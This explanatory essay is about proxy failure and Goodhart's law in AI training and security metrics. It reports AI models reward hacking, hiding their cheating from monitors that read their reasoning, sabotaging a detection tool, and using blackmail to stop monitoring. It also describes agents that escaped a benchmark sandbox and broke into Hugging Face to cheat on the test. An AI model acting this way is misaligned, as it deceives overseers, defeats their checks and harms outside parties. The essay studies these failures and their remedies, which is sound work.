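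This is proxy failure in a safety measure. V is a model that doesn't cheat, and U is reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. U was a fairly good guide to V at the start, because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks. But the model could improve U either by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, and the second was probably easier to learn. The police departments that Campbell described did much the same when they left complaints unrecorded. The consequences are worse than in the boat race, where anyone watching could see the boat going in circles, because here the training pressure made the reasoning a less reliable way for developers to notice the problem.

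In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, and talk about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The pressure therefore probably caused the decline. Google analysed only a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and the effect was modest, since most hacks remained visible at the end. Even so, the result supports the earlier experiment, in which coding systems learned to hide their intentions from a monitor.

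A model may also be able to control its reasoning before anyone thinks to test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model.

### How often current models cheat

By late 2026, models seemed to be cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic similarly found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. It thinks changes to its training environments are responsible and has some evidence for this.

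A single hacking rate is limited evidence of how a model behaves, because rates vary widely between tasks. In 2025, o3 hacked in under 1 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks, in 30 per cent on another and in all ten runs of a single task. A developer who reports a low average may have improved the model or may have averaged over tasks that are hard to cheat on. A fair comparison of two models requires the same tasks, instructions, chances to cheat and method of detection.

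A measured rate of cheating is also a proxy, and developers have good reason to reduce it. If they remove the hacks that their tests can detect, the rate will fall whether or not the undetected ones become rarer. Anthropic's assessment supports this concern, because its audits before release had given no warning that misalignment as severe as it later found was present. The company has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a security exercise that, because of a faulty set-up, has no solution within the rules, so any success is a sign of cheating.

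Outside evaluators with better access were still worried in 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This judgement concerns what the agents might do, so it is compatible with a falling rate of cheating on tests.

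### A wrong goal or a badly built task

People who accept all these results still disagree about whether the model has the wrong goal or the task was badly designed and the model did what it rewarded.

There is a good case for blaming the task. A RE-Bench task gives the model a score to raise and lets it read the scoring program, and o3 hacked far more often there than on other tasks, most of which didn't let it read the program. In the reproduction, adding one instruction turned most of the hacks into honest attempts. There were also signs that o3 realised it was being evaluated. If o3 took the exercise for a puzzle about beating a scorer, it misread its instructions and better ones would fix the problem, which is much like the defence the contractors in Texarkana gave.

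But confusion can't be the whole explanation. o3 often hacked even when told not to, and when METR asked it afterwards whether its solution was what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. This evidence is imperfect, because a model that recognises a hack when asked may not have taken the user's wishes into account while working. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3 didn't know what people wanted.

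Part of the disagreement is about words. Saying that a model has a wrong goal could mean that it has plans of its own, or only that it has learned a tendency that will show up elsewhere. The first claim is hard to test, but if the second is true, a model trained on faulty tasks should also misbehave on tasks without faults. If only the tasks were at fault, fixing them before the model went into use would be enough.

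Anthropic's study is the best test of that prediction so far, and it counts against blaming the task alone. The model sabotaged a detection tool it was working on, even though that task had no faulty scorer to exploit. The study also counts against the idea that exploiting a scorer always gives a model a bad goal, since giving the model permission to cheat prevented most of the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour. The most reasonable reading is that a faulty task explains why cheating starts, but what the model learns from cheating depends on what else the training conveys.

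Too few experiments separate these influences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a method for doing so, called trait selection decomposition, which measures how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. For reward hacking, it could help show whether a model cheats more because cheating itself earned reward or because some other habit did.

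## Optimising less and measuring better

Developers can respond to proxy failure by optimising their measure less hard or by finding a better one. Methods that optimise less hard have stronger guarantees, but each guarantee depends on knowing roughly how wrong the measure is.

### Stopping early

If V rises and then falls during training, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak, but the peak is hard to find without measuring V. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only U and a limit on how far U and V can differ.

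Their argument is geometric. A walker in a fenced field wants to get as far north as possible (V), but follows a faulty compass that points 30 degrees east of north (U). In the open, every 100 metres of walking takes the walker 87 metres north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 10 degrees south of east. Every 100 metres along it still takes the walker 34 metres in the compass's direction, but also 17 metres south.

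Training is similar. If one plots each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies fill a many-sided shape, and a reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in U's direction until it reaches a side of the shape, then along that side. At each change of direction, progress on U slows and the risk that V will fall increases.

Suppose the walker knows only that true north is within an angle *θ* of the compass's direction. The rule is to stop once progress on U, per unit of distance, falls below sin *θ* times its rate in the open. For 30 degrees, sin *θ* is 0.5, so the walker stops at the fence, where progress would be 34, below the threshold of 50. V can't fall before that point, wherever true north lies within the limit, but it might fall afterwards.

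Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. V rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 trials without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule is pessimistic. It would also stop the walker at a fence running north-west, where every 100 metres walked gains only 26 metres in the compass's direction but 71 metres of north. On average, using the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, and it can leave V lower than full optimisation would.

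The guarantee also disappears if *θ* is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating *θ* from a sample of expert judgements, but calculating the distances for a large model also requires a lot of compute. Watching for warning signs requires less. Wang and colleagues describe a sharp drop in activity in a language model's final layer as the model starts to ignore the user's request and produce a template that scores well, but no theorem guarantees that this sign will appear in time.

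### Staying near a trusted policy

The usual penalty for straying from the original model lets training continue but lowers the reward as the trained model moves further away. How well this works depends on how one measures distance. The standard penalty compares the probabilities the two models assign to actions in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing how often the two models reach each situation and take each action there.

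The difference matters in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At any moment, the optimised policy gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one, so the standard penalty is small. But the effects accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the trusted policy.

The paper also replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the χ² divergence:

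χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) (P(*x*)/Q(*x*) − 1).

The χ² divergence depends on the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it heavily penalises a policy that often takes actions the trusted policy almost never takes. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.15, the χ² divergence would be about 100,000.

With distance measured this way, the penalty comes with a guarantee. Suppose that U and V have a correlation of *r* under the trusted policy, and that the new policy does nothing the trusted one never does. Then V must have improved if U has risen by more than

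√((1 − *r*²) χ²)

standard deviations. If *r* is 0.8 and χ² is 1, U has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

The table gives the true reward in three of the paper's simulations. Higher is better, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| | Trusted policy | No penalty | Standard penalty | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
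| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

For insulin, the new penalty achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement on the trusted policy, while the standard one achieved none. For pandemic policy, the new penalty achieved only 11 per cent. Any such penalty probably rules out good policies that are very different from the trusted one.

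These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers report each one at the strength that worked best, and finding that strength required measuring V. The choice between comparing actions and comparing situations matters for agents that take many steps, which are now common, but not for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's summary gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores the possibility of causing a crash. A quantiliser would work as follows:

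1. Start from a trusted distribution over plans, such as how likely a human trader is to choose each one.
2. Rank the plans by U, here the expected profit.
3. Keep the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. So if *c* is a cost that U leaves out, and *c* is never negative,

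E[*c*] under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c*] under the trusted distribution.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and human traders have a 0.001 probability of choosing a plan that causes one, so the trusted cost is 0.001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1. It reaches that limit only if every plan that causes a crash is among the most profitable 1 per cent. An agent that maximised profit would have no such limit, because the most profitable plan might be certain to cause a crash.

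The bound is useless if *q* is no larger than the chance of a crash under the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.001, it only guarantees that the chance of a crash is at most 1, which is true of any agent. A bound of 10 per cent is also inadequate if that chance of disaster is intolerable. Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. An agent that quantilises three decisions in a row with *q* = 0.01 can make a particular sequence up to a million times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Quantilising the whole sequence at once avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole sequences.

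In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) identified another gap, which appears when U leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose that 1 per cent of trusted plans do hidden good worth 1,000, another 1 per cent do hidden harm of the same size, and the rest do neither. The average hidden effect is zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe. But if the harmful plans are the most profitable, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 will choose only those plans.

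Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simple games, quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the proxy, one of which learned to lean forward and fall over instead of hopping. But imitating the human demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilising in two of the games. Quantilising clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, where the theory offered no guarantee.

Best-of-*n* sampling is similarly limited because it can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely. This reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, which is consistent with what Gao and his co-authors found: quality eventually fell as *n* grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a more selective restraint, which lowers the scores of answers the reward model is likely to be uncertain about and then picks the answer with the highest score.

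### Combining and repairing measures

A reward model's errors depend partly on accidents of its training, such as its random starting point. Developers can therefore train several and use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest, so that an answer has to fool all of them to do well. Such ensembles help, but they remove only the errors that their members don't share. If each of *k* models has an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

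*σ*² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

With *ρ* = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share the raters' errors. If the raters liked flattery, every model in the ensemble will probably reward it. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a study of reward models stored at reduced precision, cites earlier work whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

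Another approach is to measure several qualities separately. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that rate different aspects of an answer, checklists written for a particular request, and models that score each step of the reasoning. An extra measure can also close a specific loophole. For example, vision models asked to draw a box around an object can raise their hit rate by drawing it around the whole picture, so some developers have added a penalty for larger boxes.

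Training usually still needs a single number, so someone has to weight the measures, and wrong weights alone can sacrifice one quality for another, as in Cross and colleagues' restaurant example. Developers can instead turn some measures into limits, for instance by rewarding helpfulness only while a separate measure of harm stays low. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the limits.

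For coding tasks, it may be simpler to repair the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. It learned to cheat nearly every time. It also became more likely to misbehave in other evaluations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained on a version without the loopholes showed no such increase in misbehaviour. This is good evidence that repair works once developers know what to repair, but the researchers had built these loopholes themselves, whereas developers usually have to find them.

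### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers can keep a measure and change how the system interprets it. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats its stated reward as evidence about V instead of as V itself.

Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot for quick trips and tests it only on roads and grass. The reward doesn't mention ponds because there were none. An ordinary agent would treat driving through a pond as free. Under inverse reward design, the robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate what the designer wanted:

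P(V | U) ∝ P(U | V) P(V).

P(U | V) is high if optimising U would have produced good results, judged by V, in the designer's test cases. Those cases had no ponds, so a goal that forbids driving into ponds fits the evidence as well as one that ignores them. A cautious robot will therefore go round ponds, but it may also avoid many unfamiliar things that are harmless. The robot also needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the right one.

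*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a similar idea without estimating probabilities. Its method considers every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the trusted policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. In five simulated environments, it had better worst-case results than the method of *Correlated Proxies*, as expected, since it optimises the worst case. Its average results were also better and steadier over a large range of correlations. If V is a weighted sum of known features, developers can use the worst-case weights to see which mistakes in the reward would do the most harm. But they still have to guess the correlation, and the proxy provides no evidence about situations that the trusted policy never reaches.

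### Permission to take the shortcut

When developers can't remove every loophole, they can try to change what a model learns from using one. Anthropic tried this by telling its model that cheating was acceptable in training. Researchers call this technique **inoculation prompting**.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that learn from fixed examples. In one experiment, every example solved a programming problem by returning a memorised value that passed the one visible test. The researchers added to each problem an instruction to write code that worked only on that test. When they later gave the model ordinary requests, it cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four wordings of the instruction, it also did better than before training. This is probably because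 the instruction explains the cheating, so the model doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks it to.

Small changes to an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Developers can screen candidate instructions before training, because those that produce the most bad behaviour at that stage tend to work best during training. The two were correlated at 0.57 to 0.90, but the screening failed on a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

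Giving a model permission to cheat during reinforcement learning doesn't stop the cheating and may speed it up. But Jose and Stastny found that models given permission ended up about as well behaved in other situations as models that had never learned to cheat. They also note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

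Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted this view and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So developers can't tell whether permission has worked by asking the model about cheating.

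*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that keeps more of the information in a faulty reward by labelling training tasks according to how they are evaluated. The model can then learn how its behaviour should change under better evaluation. So far, only two small experiments support the method.

### Is every repair just a new proxy?

A sceptic could say that none of these methods escapes Goodhart's law. An ensemble, a checklist and a repaired test are still proxies, and further training may exploit their remaining errors. Cross and colleagues' theorem that a single wrong value can be catastrophic seems to make repair pointless.

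But that theorem is about an optimiser with unlimited power. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of a million states have random proxy values between 0 and 1. If the true values are evenly spread between 0 and 0.9, a perfect optimiser gets an average true value of only 0.45. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth of states by proxy value gets an average of about 0.85, because it chooses a wrongly valued state only about 2 per cent of the time. Even if all the wrongly valued states were in the top tenth, it would choose one only 10 per cent of the time.

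The perfect optimiser would still fail if errors fell to 0.1 per cent of states, because about 100 states would still have false values above 0.9. The same reduction would cut the quantiliser's mistakes to about 0.2 per cent. A better measure therefore helps most when optimisation is limited. The formulas above imply the same trade-off. Halving the trusted cost lets a quantiliser halve *q* with no change in the bound, and raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.95 roughly halves the rise in U needed to guarantee an improvement in V.

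This is a good reply to the claim that repair is pointless, but to use any of these guarantees, a developer has to estimate *θ*, *r* or the trusted cost, which means measuring V in at least some cases. That is easier than measuring V throughout training, because people can judge a sample of ordinary behaviour, but rare disasters are harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a trusted policy causes a disaster in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, a developer would need to observe about 3,000 independent trials without a disaster. Caution also reduces performance immediately, so a developer with competitors has a reason to assume that the proxy is more accurate than it is.

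## Security measures that became targets

In security, the goal V is usually that something doesn't happen. A company wants nobody to break into its computers, and if nobody does, there is nothing to see. A year with no detected break-ins may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that somebody got in unnoticed.

Serious break-ins are also too rare to be a useful measure. Suppose one firm has a 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year and another has a 10 per cent chance. The first has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and the second has a 35 per cent chance. Ten years of records may therefore not show which firm has twice the risk. The records also leave out any harm to outsiders whom attackers reach through a firm's machines.

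Security teams count frequent events, such as alerts, clicks and patches. Attackers adapt to whatever a team measures, so adversarial proxy failure is a constant risk. But many security metrics have failed without attackers being involved, because staff, managers and outside researchers acted to improve the numbers.

### A detector that is 99 per cent accurate

Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them belong to attacks. A detector raises an alert for 99 per cent of the attacks and for 1 per cent of the harmless events.

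| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector classifies 99 per cent of events correctly, yet fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are real. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99 per cent of events correctly.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system. In this example, catching every attack would add only one real alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

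Accuracy is a poor measure here even if nobody optimises it, so this isn't yet an example of Goodhart's law. The problem gets worse if managers judge analysts by how many alerts they close. Suppose the company has ten analysts and a proper investigation takes 20 minutes, so they can complete 240 in an eight-hour day. If they investigate alerts chosen at random, they will find about two of the 99 attacks and leave nearly 98 per cent of the alerts open. They could instead close every alert by dismissing them all unread, and they would be right 99 per cent of the time.

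Rewarding analysts for the number of alerts they close fails causally, because closing an alert raises the count without stopping an attack. It is also a cobra effect, because the managers' own incentive gives analysts a reason to inflate the count. Managers could secretly add fake attacks to the queue and count how many the analysts catch. That count would be closer to the true goal, V, but only if the fakes resemble real attacks. Many organisations also struggle to make fakes realistic when they test their staff with fake emails.

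### Phishing tests and compulsory training

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. Many organisations send their own staff simulated phishing emails, count the clicks, and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The click rate is a proxy for how easily a real attacker could get in.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. The hospital system divided 19,789 employees into five groups and, over eight months of 2023, sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had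 just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made far more difference. 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four trained groups |
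|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A security manager who has to report a falling click rate could therefore cut it by 29 points, about 17 times the average effect of training, by switching from the vacation email to the password email. This is a causal failure, because emails that are easier to spot lower the click rate without making anyone harder to deceive. The failure needn't be deliberate. Ho and colleagues point out that click rates fell over time in some earlier studies that had no control group, so the emails may have become less convincing.

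Training did so little partly because few people received much of it. In a typical campaign, only the roughly 10 per cent of staff who clicked saw a training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than 24 per cent of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they had chosen to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

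In an earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that voluntary training after a click didn't help and may have made people more likely to click again. A smaller follow-up by the same group found a slight benefit, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well, so the training may help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists.

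The monthly click rate also understates the organisation's exposure. In the hospital trial, 9.7 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. An attacker may need only one click. If 1,000 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that nobody does is about one in 600 million. Halving the click rate raises that chance only to about one in 23,000. Fewer clicks still mean fewer stolen passwords, but an organisation of this size has to assume that somebody will click and have defences that still work after that.

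Compliance figures are even further from V. The US health department recommends annual security training for medium and large healthcare organisations, and many employers also provide it to satisfy regulators or insurers. In an average month of the trial, 83.7 per cent of staff were up to date with their training. Ho and colleagues found no significant relation between how recently staff had completed it and whether they clicked. Those who had last completed it more than a year earlier did about as well as those who had finished within the past month.

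This part of the study wasn't randomised and couldn't compare trained staff with people who had never been trained, so it can't rule out a lasting benefit from the annual course. Such a benefit is unlikely, because earlier research found that what people learn from these courses tends to fade within months. The hospital system could probably have raised its compliance rate to 100 per cent without reducing clicks.

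### Counting vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Software projects publish theirs in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so they are easy to count. But the count depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are:

flaws → count ← searching.

A count of vulnerabilities can be misleading, as the recent history of curl shows. Curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, installed perhaps 30 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *The pressure*, written in May 2026, its founder Daniel Stenberg expected the project to publish 30 vulnerabilities before the middle of the year, and at least twice as many by the end. Reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024, mostly from people using AI. Yet every vulnerability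 found in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity. The record count probably resulted from more searching, not worse code.

Comparing products by their CVE counts would penalise the projects that people examine most closely. A project judged this way could improve its count by discouraging people from looking for vulnerabilities.

Counting fixed vulnerabilities fails differently, because trivial fixes count as much as vital ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl would bring its October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. The flaw was only the third high-severity vulnerability the project had published since 2021. The release also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities, so the serious one made up less than 5 per cent of its security fixes.

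Deciding what counts as a vulnerability takes judgement. Anthropic runs a free service that uses AI to look for security flaws in important open-source software. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once in November 2026. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Forty-one of the 45 findings were useful to some degree, but measuring the service by the vulnerabilities it claimed would overstate the number accepted ninefold. The maintainers had also become stricter by then, so the same findings might have produced a higher count a year earlier.

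### Severity scores

Since vulnerabilities differ so much, many organisations rely on a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a few standard questions into a number from 0 to 10. Security scanners look for installed software with known flaws and raise an alert if a flaw's score is above some threshold. Some companies' contracts require them to deal with these alerts within a fixed number of days.

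*CVSS is dead to us*, an essay Stenberg published in January 2025, describes a case where this went badly. Curl's security team rated a flaw as low severity because it could cause harm only in unusual circumstances. The team doesn't use CVSS, so the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds missing scores to the catalogue, gave the flaw 9.1, in the "critical" range. News sites reported it. Stenberg spent part of a Sunday filling in the calculator himself, got 5.3, and asked CISA to lower its score at least that far. CISA changed it to 3.4 within 90 minutes, without explanation.

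One case can't show how often scores are wrong, but it shows how much a score can depend on who answers the questions. CISA has to score flaws in many kinds of software and can't have experts in them all. The calculator also has no input for how many people use the affected feature. In John and colleagues' terms, this is an open failure, because the measure was poor before anybody optimised it. The thresholds then add a causal failure. Stenberg reports that scanner alerts have led some users to delete parts of their operating system, which stops the alerts but may leave the users worse off.

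Readers who defended CVSS replied that the published number is only a starting point, which each organisation should adjust for its own systems. This fairly describes how CVSS should work, but adjusting the number takes time and knowledge that people who rely on a single number usually lack.

### Bug bounties and the flood of reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and privately report vulnerabilities. Curl's bounty began in April 2019 and worked well for several years, with more than 15 per cent of reports identifying real vulnerabilities. In all, it paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

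In 2025 the share of reports that described real flaws fell below 5 per cent, as people sent in long, plausible, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers had to read about 19 invalid reports for every valid one, up from fewer than six. The size of the payments helps explain why people sent them. At the average payment, a report with a one-in-twenty chance of success was worth nearly $60 to its sender, which is poor pay for a day of skilled work but good pay for a few minutes with a chatbot. This is the cobra effect again, except that the incentive had existed for years and only the effort needed to exploit it had changed.

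Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a free software news site that reported on one of his talks. He started asking people submitting reports whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The maintainers rejected charging people to submit one, partly because it would also deter people who had found real flaws.

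The useless reports soon stopped. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 or 16 per cent of reports were again identifying real vulnerabilities, although nearly every report now involved AI and reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

Removing the payment probably helped, but nobody can say how much. Money can't be the whole explanation for the rise in reports during 2025, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, didn't see a similar rise. AI tools were also improving quickly, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they too were receiving more and better reports.

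Better reports created a new problem, because the maintainers had to act on them. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on security reports, and his wife became worried about his hours. The project refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) judges the pause a success because the maintainers rested, no emergency arose, and no worried company bought a support contract to get help during the break. Stenberg admitted that he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited. A month without an emergency is weak evidence of safety, as is a year without one.

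From 26 October the project told people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he saw no alternative. The project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal and get someone else to assign a CVE number. He also thought there was little risk of people posting serious flaws in public by mistake, since researchers almost never understate what they have found.

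Many of the new reports described combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. This looks like the extremal mechanism. People searching by hand probably looked mostly at commonly used features, so a confirmed vulnerability was a fair sign of danger to users. AI systems can search far beyond those features, where a finding can meet the definition of a vulnerability but threaten almost nobody. Fixing it raises the count but takes time from work that would protect users more.

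The reports were still arriving in December. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) mentions 25 new low-severity findings from Anthropic's service, which curl's maintainers put aside until they had finished a release that already covered 19 vulnerabilities. But the maintainers can't safely ignore reports, because they also learned of the serious flaw fixed in October from one.

Google had similar trouble with its open-source bounty and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards, suspended its payments for a different reason. Paying for more discoveries makes sense only while discovery is the bottleneck, and according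 to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*, the company that hosts the fund said that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them.

### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

AI developers also use tests to show that their models are safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such tests measured anything beyond general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

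Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences tracked capability closely. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher "alignment" score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The mechanism is causal, since greater capability can raise the score without making the model safer in the ways that matter.

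The result from Ren and colleagues shows only that a rising score on these two tests is weak evidence of work specifically on safety. A test that correlates highly with capability may still be useful, because more capable systems may have fewer accidents, although they can also do more harm in the wrong hands. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

The models in that study are now old, and some later tests are less open to the criticism. For example, more capable models don't always do better on tests for reward hacking, since o3 cheated more than its predecessor, o1-preview. But developers can still train away the cheating that a test detects and leave the rest, which is the other weakness described earlier. Fixed tests can also fail in the adversarial way. In 2025, researchers found that defences with near-perfect scores on such tests failed against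 attackers who adapted to them.

### When security metrics work

An organisation that gave up measuring would have to rely on its record of break-ins, which can easily mislead for a decade, or on its security vendors' claims. We know that phishing training achieves so little only because researchers measured it. Ho and colleagues used the same click rate that makes such a poor target, but it worked for them because they had a control group and every group received the same emails. The hospital system had also promised that the results wouldn't affect anyone's job, so staff had little reason to game the test.

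The share of reports that curl's maintainers confirm has also remained a fairly reliable measure. It fell when the useless reports arrived and recovered when they stopped. People who send reports can't easily inflate it because the maintainers decide which reports are real, although the maintainers can change it by becoming stricter.

Bug bounties can also survive if they pay for something difficult. Google paid out a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. Its new rewards favour complex flaws that still take human expertise to find. This protects the programme only while AI systems can't find such flaws cheaply.

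Even a crude severity score may be much better than none. The ten analysts described earlier can investigate 240 of their 10,098 daily alerts, and find about two attacks if they choose at random. If a score put half of the attacks among the top 200 alerts, the analysts would find about 50 attacks a day by investigating those 200. They could spend the other 40 investigations on alerts drawn at random from the rest, which would turn up a missed attack about once every five days. More frequent finds would be a sign that attackers had learned how to get a low score.

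## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a security test harmed a company that had no part in it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. Several hundred agents running those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did it to cheat on the test.

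Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own test was the source, and said so publicly the next day.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real software flaws, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark is meant to measure skill at turning known flaws into working attacks (V), but it scores whether the agent submits the right flag (U).

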